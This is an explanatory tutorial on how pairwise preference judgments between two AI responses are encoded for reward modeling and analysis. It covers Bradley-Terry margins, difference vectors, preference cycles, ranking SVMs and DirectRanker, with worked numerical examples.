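# How to represent a comparison between two responses for analysis and learning

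## What a pairwise judgment records and what an encoding must keep

A pairwise judgment is a decision that one of two things is better than the other. Psychologists and sports statisticians fitted models to such judgments long before computer scientists did. In current AI work, the two things are usually language models' answers to the same question, and the judge is a person or another model. The method is attractive because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give each one a calibrated score.

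A choice between two answers needs a fixed form, called an encoding, before anyone can study it or learn from it. The encoding can be a number, a list of numbers, or a piece of text. Encodings differ in which facts about the two answers they keep, and anyone who works from the encoding alone doesn't have the rest.

### The record

The basic record contains a prompt, two responses to it (a *response pair*, A and B) and a *preference label*, usually a single bit, that marks the response the judge preferred. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write it as (p, r_A, r_B, y), with y = 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins. Other researchers drop the label and list the preferred response first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from such a triplet, (x, y⁺, y⁻), where x is the context,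 y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reproduces a real record in which the prompt asks for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. The rejected response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the chosen one includes the remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator may have found the remark funny, misread it, or clicked the wrong button. The four parts of the record are consistent with all three explanations.

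Some datasets record more than which response was preferred. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 samples for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with three to five annotators each. Every annotator chose a grade from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with zero excluded, and wrote a justification, or *rationale*, of 10 to 50 words. For each pair, the team kept the three grades that agreed most and averaged them, rounding to a whole number. They discarded pairs on which even those three grades differed by more than two points. Pairs that averaged to zero after rounding stayed in the public release, but the team did not train on them. The labels used for training have therefore already been edited, and this editing removes many of the pairs that divided the annotators.

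A label's meaning also depends on what the annotators thought they were doing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose 3,603 annotators were told to rely solely on their own opinion, whereas Wang and colleagues asked their programmers to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. They add that some labels record no preference, because the form required an answer from annotators who had no preference. No encoding can repair these labels, because they look exactly like the others.

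### Who uses the records

The largest use of pairwise judgments is training *reward models*, which learn from preference labels to score responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, sort the applications of reward models by stage. A reward model can pick the best of several candidate answers while a system is running, filter model-written text before it becomes training data, or supply the signal that reinforcement learning maximizes.

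A second group of users wants to rank chatbots. On public "arena" sites, visitors vote on which chatbot is better, and the operators turn the votes into one score per chatbot. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a case with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons.

Auditors read the records to find out what a model would learn from a dataset. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) condenses a set of preferences into principles that a person can read and check for bias. Movva and colleagues audited seven datasets and found that on LMArena, refusing the user's request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower among responses of equal length. A developer who trained on those votes without checking them would train the model against refusals, including refusals of toxic requests.

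The league table doesn't require reasons for the judgments, while an audit is mostly about those reasons. Reasons also matter in reward modeling, because the model will score responses unlike any in its training data, and those scores depend on which features it learned to associate with winning.

### From two responses to a probability

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text so that a program can work with it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses one with 4,096 entries. Most reward models compute the embedding and the score in one pass. Their builders replace a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. This number is the score, written r(x, A) for response A to prompt x.

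The *Bradley-Terry model* links scores to choices:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, and its input is the *margin*. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 2 gives A an 88% chance of winning, and a margin of −2 gives A a 12% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 105 and 103, and a score is meaningful only relative to the scores it is compared with.

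To train the model, developers minimize the average over all records of the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs where it scores the rejected response well above the preferred one. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, in the limit, this procedure finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true rates at which one response beats another. Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), with frequently compared pairs counting for more. If no scores can reproduce those rates, as happens when preferences form a cycle, the result is only the nearest approximation.

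The Bradley-Terry formula rests on an assumption about why people disagree. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, each response has one fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to each response, and the annotator picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. (If the difference has a normal distribution instead, the result is an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone.) This treats two annotators who want different things from an answer as if they were measuring the same value with different errors. That seems a fair description of a dispute over arithmetic, but it seems less fair for a dispute over tone.

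Sun and colleagues also explain why a reward model depends so heavily on its input. Each chatbot in the arena played over 26,000 matches on average, enough to estimate its score directly. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model instead computes scores from features that many responses share, so its score for a response it has never seen depends entirely on those features.

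A margin has *antisymmetry* if swapping A and B only reverses its sign: m(A, B) = −m(B, A). Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the chance that A wins when A comes first and the chance that B wins when B comes first then add up to 1. A difference of two scores is always antisymmetric, but people's judgments sometimes depend on position. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. An antisymmetric margin between identical items is always zero, so it cannot represent this effect. This is useful for measuring quality, but it loses information about how annotators behave. The effect can also be small. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the average grade was −0.003 on the scale from −3 to 3.

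### An example with three features

Suppose a user asks a factual question, and three features describe each response: whether it is correct (0 or 1), its length in hundreds of words, and whether it uses a list (0 or 1).

| Feature | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Length (hundreds of words) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| List | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Response A has features (1, 1, 0), response B has features (0, 3, 1), and A wins. The last column is the *difference vector*, A's features minus B's.

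The record does not establish that A won for being correct, though most readers will assume so. A was also shorter and had no list, so an annotator who hates lists and never checks facts would have left the same label. Many different weightings of the three features fit it equally well. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The student might like small classes and a liberal arts focus, or names early in the alphabet. Both explanations fit the choice, but most people would guess the first because of their background knowledge. A standard Bradley-Terry model, Wojtowicz and colleagues argue, treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause, and in an embedding there are thousands of differences. One remedy is to ask people for more than the choice. In the mushroom-foraging task of *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*,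 where mushrooms vary in color, shape and weight, people also state preferences about single features.

Other comparisons can partly narrow down why A won. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When only one response had list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If similar annotators judged the example, A's lack of a list is probably not why it won. But that inference comes from other people's choices about other prompts, not from the label on this pair.

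### Five questions for any encoding

1. Does it predict the winner? The usual test is accuracy: on pairs kept out of training, how often does the sign of the margin match the label? Perfect accuracy is out of reach, because people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. If the two sessions were independent draws, even a predictor that knew which response each person usually favors would match at most about 80% of labels (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). That is a rough figure from a small sample, but it shows how little headroom there can be. Accuracy is also a blunt instrument. When Wu flipped 10% of the training labels at random, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

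2. Does it respect a swap? An encoding may guarantee antisymmetry, or it may leave the model to learn it from examples.

3. Can someone recover the reason from it? With only the encoding of the example in hand, an analyst might or might not be able to tell that the two responses differed in correctness, and how much that counted.

4. Can it express preferences that depend on context or form cycles? Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favor informality and jokes, which annotators in two other datasets mark down, so a single fixed weight for humor would be wrong somewhere.

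5. What does it cost for K responses? Scoring each response separately takes K runs of the model. Comparing every pair takes K(K − 1)/2, which for 16 responses is 120, or 240 if the model has to see both orders.

### Three meanings of "why"

The third question is harder than it looks, because people who ask why A won may be asking for different things.

Rationales give the annotator's own account of a choice, and they tend to sound sensible. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the same series as Wang and colleagues', 90.1% of justifications mention factors close to helpfulness or correctness, 5.9% mention style and 1.4% mention agreement with the user. The paper credits its guidance to annotators to focus on substance, but the guidance may also have taught them which reasons sound respectable. Wu's experiment gives reason to doubt such explanations. Fifty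 participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but in 200 trials the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice in 91% of those trials. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected text as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Stated reasons still carry some information. Movva and colleagues compared annotators' explanations with features that their method had found without using those explanations, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active on the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

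"Why" may also mean whatever predicts labels across many pairs. The 65.5% figure for structured responses and the penalty for refusals on LMArena are reasons in this sense. Movva and colleagues call such features correlates because they cannot be sure that any of them influenced an annotator's choice. They also observe that a model can learn a feature whether or not it is causal, so this may well be the right sense for a developer who wants to forecast what a reward model will learn.

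In the strictest sense, a reason for a verdict is a feature that would change the verdict if someone altered it and left everything else alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that a feature can predict a reward model's scores without affecting them. If the negative responses in a dataset also have more typos, comparing average scores for positive and negative responses will suggest that the model responds to sentiment, even if it responds only to typos. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed reason by editing the responses. Adding the behavior to the losing response should raise its score, and removing it from the winning response should lower its score. A reward model can rescore an edited response in moments, but a human annotator has to judge the edited pair afresh, so this kind of evidence about people takes more effort to collect.

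The three senses of "reason" can identify different features in the example. The annotator writes that A is accurate. Across the dataset, brevity is the best predictor of winning because the correct answers are mostly short. When someone corrects the error in B but keeps its 300 words and its list, the annotator switches to B. Correctness is the reason in the first and third senses, and length is the reason in the second.

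The simplest encoding is a single number, the difference between the two responses' scores. A difference vector has one number per feature, and *concatenation* keeps both responses' vectors by placing them end to end. A *joint encoder* takes both responses as one input instead of producing a vector for each. To find the reasons behind a judgment, researchers split difference vectors with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a vector as a few active features from a larger learned set, or build *contrast pairs*, two texts that differ in one chosen respect. A comparison can also be encoded as a rationale, which describes it in words.

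## Reducing the comparison to a difference of two scores

The most common encoding keeps only the margin, the difference between the two responses' scores. A reward model scores each response independently of the other.

### From search results to reward models

Search engineers used this encoding well before anyone trained a reward model. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked et al., 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network that orders web pages by their relevance to a query. The data covered 17,004 queries, with up to 1,000 pages per query and 569 features per page. People had rated some of the pages from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match), and these ratings yielded about 3.5 million pairs. RankNet was trained to give the higher-rated page in each pair the higher score, using the same logistic loss that reward models use now.

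RankNet learned from pairs, but it takes one page at a time as input. Comparing every pair among 1,000 pages takes 499,500 evaluations, while scoring each page takes 1,000, and Burges and colleagues judged that evaluating pairs would be "prohibitively slow" for many applications. On held-out queries, their best network reached 0.488 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top results, compared with 0.460 for the best older method. Burges later wrote in a Microsoft retrospective, *RankNet*, that the network trained in a couple of hours on one machine, while the company's previous system took several days on a cluster. A successor, LambdaRank, multiplies RankNet's update for each pair by how much swapping the two pages would change the ranking measure. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) adapts this method to financial prediction.

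*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the encoding to behavior. People watched two short clips of an agent acting and picked the better one, and a network learned rewards whose totals over the clips predicted the choices. The paper compares the difference in reward to the difference in Elo points between two chess players. With language models, responses replace the clips. In the standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes, the score is the reward model's output at the last token (word fragment) of the response, and developers discard the outputs at earlier tokens. Someone who has only the score can't tell which sentence raised or lowered it.

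### One training step

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient of the loss for one pair as

∇L = (σ(d) − 1) · ∇(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where d is the margin in favor of the preferred response. A gradient is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the model's parameters change, and training moves the parameters the opposite way to reduce the loss. The first factor measures the error. Its size is 0.88 when the preferred response trails by 2, 0.5 when the scores are level and 0.12 when the preferred response leads by 2. The second factor is the direction that widens the gap fastest.

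In the earlier example of a factual question, A is correct, 100 words long and has no list, while B is wrong, 300 words long and has a list. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of correctness, length in hundreds of words and list use, with all three weights starting at 0. The margin is 0, so the first factor is −0.5. Because the score is a weighted sum, the second factor is the difference vector, (1, −2, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, −2, −1) to the weights, which become 0.05, −0.10 and −0.05. The margin for this pair rises to 0.3, which raises A's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 57%.

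Length accounts for 0.2 of that 0.3. Even if the annotator picked A because it was correct, and wrote that down, the step would have been the same, because it depends on the current margin, which response won and how far apart the two are on each feature. The choice of units also affects the step. If the developer measures length in thousands of words, the length difference shrinks to −0.2 and length contributes about 2% of the new margin. Later pairs can correct a bad split of credit between the features if some of them compare a long correct answer with a short wrong one. If correct answers are always shorter, preference labels can't separate correctness from length.

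In a language model, the embedding takes the place of the three features. Xie and colleagues show that the update to the scoring layer has size |σ(d) − 1| times the distance between the two embeddings. Two pairs that the model gets equally wrong can therefore produce very different updates, and a pair of nearly identical texts produces a small one. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest embeddings and the weakest updates, although a single logical error can decide such a pair. Their method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its embeddings, relative to a running average. They report gains of more than 5% in the reasoning category. NormBT gives fine distinctions more weight, but it adds no information about which distinction decided the pair.

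### Why a score has no meaning on its own

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the margin alone, so the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Call it f(x) for prompt x:

(r(x, A) + f(x)) − (r(x, B) + f(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, no number of preference labels can determine the offset f. Burges and colleagues considered this an advantage, since the network doesn't have to learn an offset that has no effect on the ranking.

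Using only score differences causes a problem when someone compares scores across prompts. A reward model may score most answers to a cooking question near 8 and most answers to a tax question near −3, even if the cooking answers are no better. A developer who filters training data with a fixed cutoff, say 5, is then selecting prompts as much as responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that relative scores give no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response.

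Reinforcement learning mostly escapes the problem. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by some f(x), and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal model under the usual objective. That objective is to maximize average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to

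π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability. Adding f(x) multiplies the weight of every response to x by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The popular algorithm GRPO removes the offset more directly. As *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) sets it out for robots, GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the whole group shares a prompt, f(x) is gone.

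Multiplying the scores changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling them turns a margin of 2 into 4 and a predicted 88% into 98%, so the labels constrain the scale. But the margin measures how predictable the annotators' choice is, which can differ from the size of the improvement. A tiny improvement gets a large margin if every annotator notices and rewards it. If half the annotators miss a big improvement and choose at random, the better response wins only 75% of the time, which is a margin of about 1.1. Developers often rescale the scores anyway. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) treats the scale as arbitrary and sets the standard deviation of the scores to 0.05, because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale. *DARC* (2026) normalizes the scores from several reward models within each prompt before combining them, since both offset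 and scale can differ from model to model.

### A cycle that no scores can fit

A difference of scores also ranks the responses, but a group of people may not have a consistent ranking. Suppose three annotators compare responses A, B and C.

| What the annotator cares about | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B, C |
| Brevity | B, C, A |
| Warmth | C, A, B |

Each annotator is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. This is a *cyclic preference*, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

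The Bradley-Terry model predicts 2/3 for a pair only when the margin equals the log-odds, log((2/3) / (1/3)) = log 2, or about 0.69. The scores would therefore have to satisfy r(A) − r(B) = log 2, r(B) − r(C) = log 2 and r(C) − r(A) = log 2. No three scores can satisfy all three equations, because the left sides sum to 0, with each score added once and subtracted once, while the right sides sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08.

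Burges and colleagues showed that if differences of scores determine the probabilities, and A beats B with probability p and B beats C with probability q, then A must beat C with probability pq / (1 + 2pq − p − q). When p and q are both 2/3, this probability is 0.8, whereas the annotators put it at 1/3.

Training on such data still runs without any error message. It settles on three equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, exactly as it would if the three responses were copies of one another. (Models that give each response a vector and multiply the two vectors can represent a cycle.)

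### What a richer embedding does to the disagreement

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how the embedding affects this failure. Each annotator has a private value for each response and chooses with random noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but the values may differ across annotators. The pooled probability that the first response in a pair wins is denoted p. The reward model computes an embedding φ of each response and then a score from the embedding, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

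Let p_φ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from the given one. The excess loss, meaning the loss above what a perfect predictor of p would suffer, then splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(margin))].

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and E is the average over prompts and pairs. Dong and colleagues call the first part the *embedding loss*, the information φ loses by merging different responses. The second is the *agreement cost*, the remaining gap between the merged preferences and a single score's predictions. The split is exact because the model must output one margin for each group of merged pairs. Its error on a group is the scatter of the true probabilities around their average plus the distance from that average to the prediction, much as mean squared error splits into variance and squared bias.

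Their example is the 2/3 cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Suppose A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges A with C. Because B loses to A as often as it beats C, it wins half the time against the merged pair, and the cycle is lost. An embedding that keeps both features distinguishes all three and preserves the cycle. The losses below are in natural-log units, averaged over pairs drawn at random with replacement.

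| Embedding | Embedding loss | Lowest possible agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The richer embedding turned one kind of loss into the other and left the total where it was.

By the general theorem, the excess loss is at least twice the mean squared gap between p and p_φ, plus a term that grows with the frequency and strength of the cycles visible through the embedding. For the example with both features, this bound is about 0.012, which is valid but loose. As the embedding grows, the first term can't increase. The second term can increase or decrease, but Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on it can't decrease.

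They need two assumptions for this. The first is nesting, which means that a larger embedding must preserve every distinction that a smaller one makes, as happens when a developer only adds coordinates. The second limits the margins so that the model is never more confident about a pair than p_φ is. This second condition seems stronger than Dong and colleagues suggest when they call it mild. If the annotators split evenly on a pair, the condition forces the two scores to be equal, even though the scores that best fit the whole dataset may differ for that pair.

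The paper also concludes that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal. When embeddings are nested, the largest can be suboptimal under the limit on margins, or if training stops short of the best scores. Otherwise, a model that receives a larger embedding can ignore the extra coordinates and reproduce any score it could have computed from a smaller one, so the best attainable total never gets worse as the embedding grows.

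Dong and colleagues measured both parts of the loss as they increased the number of embedding dimensions. For the synthetic data, they simulated annotator types whose values combine a shared ranking, a cyclic component that varies by type, and noise, and they represented each item by the first d digits of a random binary code. They also used three real datasets, Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues), and took the embeddings from off-the-shelf text encoders. In all four datasets, the embedding loss fell with dimension and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though for MT-Bench they say only that it may be. In the synthetic data, each longer code contains the shorter ones, so the best attainable total can't rise with dimension, and an intermediate minimum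 must come from how the scores were fitted or estimated.

The increasing loss of agreement is the more robust finding. The Jester and Sushi datasets help show where it comes from. One person rating or ranking a list of items can't produce a cycle, so any cycles in these datasets come from pooling different people's responses.

The same split applies to direct preference optimization (Rafailov and colleagues), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Its implicit score is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's. Dong and colleagues also studied repeated rounds in which the embedding and the reward are refitted while the responses shift toward high scores. This process doesn't guarantee that either part shrinks, and it can stop changing only when all the responses in the data have the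 same score. The total loss rose over ten rounds on synthetic data.

### Annotators who win for different reasons

In the cycle above, A beats B with the votes of annotators who want accuracy and those who want warmth, while B beats C with the votes of those who want accuracy and those who want brevity. Taken separately, each result implies a margin of log 2, which doesn't record which annotators voted for the winner. A better embedding helps the model recognize that A is accurate and C is warm, but the model still has to rank the responses the same way for everyone.

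Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that Bradley-Terry training on pooled preferences compromises between them as a Borda count does, ranking responses by their average win rate against the alternatives. A Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a response that most people find slightly better can outrank one that a minority badly needs.

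One way to avoid the cycle is to fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each user's comparisons instead of pooling them, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does. The accuracy, brevity and warmth annotators would then each get scores that match their own ranking. However, each user has to supply enough comparisons to train on, and each score still combines all of that user's reasons into one number.

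### The case for keeping one number

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a single score because it does not show when people disagree. People can reasonably judge the same response in several ways, and in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset, annotators agreed with each other only about 63% of the time. A response that half the annotators love and half hate can get the same score as one that everyone finds mediocre.

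Reducing a comparison to a difference of two scores saves compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a reward model scores a response in a single pass. Comparing every pair takes extra passes, which can use a lot of compute, since some reward models have 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning also requires a score, because the algorithm has to reward each response as it is produced, and a model that only compares would first need another response to compare it with.

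Other researchers keep the one-response input but predict a distribution of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn from B's. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the distributions all have the same bell-like shape (a Gumbel distribution) and differ only in position. The paper's 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the benchmark of human preferences, 68.3 to 63.9. The two models differ in size and base model, so neither gap isolates the effect of the encoding.

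Distributions of this kind can produce a cycle. Let A's ratings be 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three means are 5, so reducing each distribution to its mean removes the cycle.

Wang, He and colleagues argue that earlier distributional models restrict the shape of the score distribution too much. Two of them, DPL and URM, predict a mean and a variance, which can describe only a single peak. The team's model, DRM, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible score, guided by the response's embedding. Repeating this many times yields a distribution that can have any number of peaks. The team also collected repeated human annotations and found that DRM's distributions had more peaks for responses that people disagreed about. The samples can also support cautious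 choices, such as preferring a response whose pessimistic score is high, but for ordinary reinforcement learning the team averages them into one number.

Preference labels give such a model little information. In the version of DRM trained on pairs, every pair has the same target gap of 1 between winner and loser, so the model has to infer disagreement from conflicting labels on similar responses. If the predicted distribution has two peaks, annotators probably disagreed, but the peaks don't show what they disagreed about. A second version was trained on responses rated on 19 attributes, including helpfulness and coherence, and predicts a score for each attribute. However, the standard procedure averages these scores before ranking the responses.

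## Subtracting one feature vector from the other

Subtracting B's feature vector from A's gives one number per feature, showing where the two responses differ and by how much. The difference between their scores shows how far ahead one response is, but not which features account for the lead.

### Why a linear score needs only the difference

Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Write φ(A) for the feature vector of A and w for the vector of weights, so that r(A) = w · φ(A). The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. The margin is then

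m(A, B) = w · φ(A) − w · φ(B) = w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) = w · δ,

where δ is the difference vector. The middle step holds because, for every feature, weight times A's value minus weight times B's value equals weight times the gap. With a linear score, then, a model that receives only δ can predict the winner exactly as well as one that receives both vectors in full.

The margin is also a sum of one contribution per feature, which is the difference in that feature multiplied by its weight. In the earlier example of a factual question, A minus B is (1, −2, −1) for correctness, length in hundreds of words and list use. With weights of 1, −0.5 and 0, correctness contributes 1 to the margin, A's shorter length contributes 1 and list use contributes 0.

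Swapping A and B reverses the sign of every entry of δ and therefore of the margin, so antisymmetry follows automatically. Training becomes ordinary classification, in which each pair is a point and the goal is to find a flat boundary through the origin with the winner-minus-loser differences on one side. Standard logistic regression software works if the developer switches off the constant term. A constant of 0.2, for instance, would give the first of two identical responses a 55% chance of winning.

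### Ranking support vector machines

In 1999, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, studied grades such as "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant", which have an order but no fixed distances between them. They turned the prediction of grades into the classification of pairs, with x₁ − x₂ as the "combined feature vector" of a pair. For each pair they required

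z · w · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 1 − ξ,

where z is 1 if the first object has the higher grade and −1 if it has the lower one. The slack ξ is zero or more and lets some pairs miss the target. The method picks the weights that minimize ‖w‖² plus a constant times the total slack. This is a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between its two classes, applied to differences.

The resulting weight vector is a weighted sum of the training pairs' difference vectors, and only pairs at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of it contribute. An analyst who finds a surprising weight can therefore trace it to particular comparisons. Herbrich and colleagues trained this method on 6 to 24 of the 107 graded documents for one medical query. It put fewer of the remaining pairs in the wrong order than a classifier that treated the grades as unrelated categories.

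Three years later, Joachims replaced the grades with clicks in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*. If a user reads down a list of results and clicks links 1, 3 and 7, the user has probably seen link 2 and passed it over, so link 3 is preferred to link 2, and link 7 is preferred to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. Joachims rearranged the constraints to show that training on such preferences is the same problem as training an ordinary support vector machine on difference vectors. Each preference compares pages returned for the same query, much as the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

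About 20 people in an artificial intelligence unit at the University of Dortmund used Joachims's search engine, which pooled results from five others. He trained a ranking function on 260 of their queries, then mixed its results with Google's in a single list so that users couldn't tell which ranking a link came from. Users clicked more of the learned ranking's top links on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. The other 46 queries produced ties or no clicks.

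Because the model was linear, Joachims could use its weights to explain why it ranked a page higher or lower. Overlap between the query and the page's title had a weight of 0.60, a place in Google's top ten had 0.48, and being hosted by CiteSeer, an archive of scientific papers, had 0.22. He found this sensible for users who often searched for scientific material. But reading the weights one at a time can mislead. Not being ranked first by any engine had a weight of −0.38, and being outside every engine's top ten had −0.32. A page outside every top ten gets both penalties, so its score drops by 0.70, more than twice what the top-ten weight alone suggests.

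### Learning the features before subtracting

Joachims chose his features by hand. Köppel, Segner and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited*, let a neural network learn them. Their model, DirectRanker, runs each of two documents through the same network f, subtracts one output vector from the other and feeds the difference to a single output neuron:

r(x, y) = τ(w · (f(x) − f(y))).

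The neuron has no constant term, and its activation function τ must be odd, meaning τ(−t) = −τ(t), and keep the sign of its input. Köppel and colleagues proved that such a model is antisymmetric and also transitive, which means that if it ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z. The model's output is τ(g(x) − g(y)), where g(x) = w · f(x) is a single number. It is transitive because it ranks x at least as high as y exactly when g(x) ≥ g(y).

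DirectRanker therefore subtracts feature vectors internally, but its output behaves like a difference of scores. RankNet, the search-ranking network from 2005, is the special case τ(t) = tanh(t/2). This function equals 2σ(t) − 1, the Bradley-Terry probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

On a Microsoft dataset of 10,000 queries with 136 features per page, DirectRanker scored 0.440 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. An older implementation of RankNet scored 0.157, and LambdaMART, a tree-based successor to LambdaRank, scored 0.476. RankNet and DirectRanker have nearly the same structure, so the encoding is very unlikely to explain the large gap between their scores. Köppel and colleagues attribute the gap to looser constraints and a more modern training algorithm.

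The single neuron at the end makes preferences transitive because it takes a weighted sum of the difference vector. A curved function of the same vector can represent a cyclic preference. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response when the difference in length is small and the shorter one when it is large, and the margin of a response over its rival is t(3 − t²), where t is how many hundred words longer it is. This function is odd, so swapping the responses only reverses the sign. A response of 300 words beats one of 200 by 2, and 200 words beat 100 by 2. But 100 words also beat 300 by 2, because t is −2 and −2 × (3 − 4) = 2. With such a function, responses no longer have individual scores, so ranking many of them takes pairwise comparisons.

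### Three reasons that fit the same pair

The difference between A and B is (1, −2, −1), and three annotators with quite different tastes would probably all choose A. In another pair, C is correct, 400 words long and has a list, so its features are (1, 4, 1). D is wrong, 100 words long and has no list, so its features are (0, 1, 0). C minus D is (1, 3, 1).

| Weights (correctness, length, list) | Taste | Margin of A over B | Chance A wins | Margin of C over D | Chance C wins |
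|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | Wants correct answers | 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (0, −1, 0) | Wants short answers | 2 | 0.88 | −3 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0, −2) | Dislikes lists | 2 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.12 |

All three tastes give the label on A and B the same probability, so that label can't help tell them apart, but the label on C and D can. If C wins, that result is about 19 times as likely under the taste for correctness as under the taste for brevity, and about 7 times as likely as under the dislike of lists. If D wins, correctness alone looks like a poor explanation, but brevity and the dislike of lists remain hard to tell apart because they give that result similar probabilities, 0.95 and 0.88.

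These three weightings are the easiest to describe, but infinitely many others also give A a margin of 2, since any vector with w₁ − 2w₂ − w₃ = 2 does. A method that penalizes large weights, such as a support vector machine, will choose weights that point in the same direction as the difference vector. At a margin of 2, those weights are 1/3, −2/3 and −1/3, so length accounts for two thirds of the margin, as it did after the single training step.

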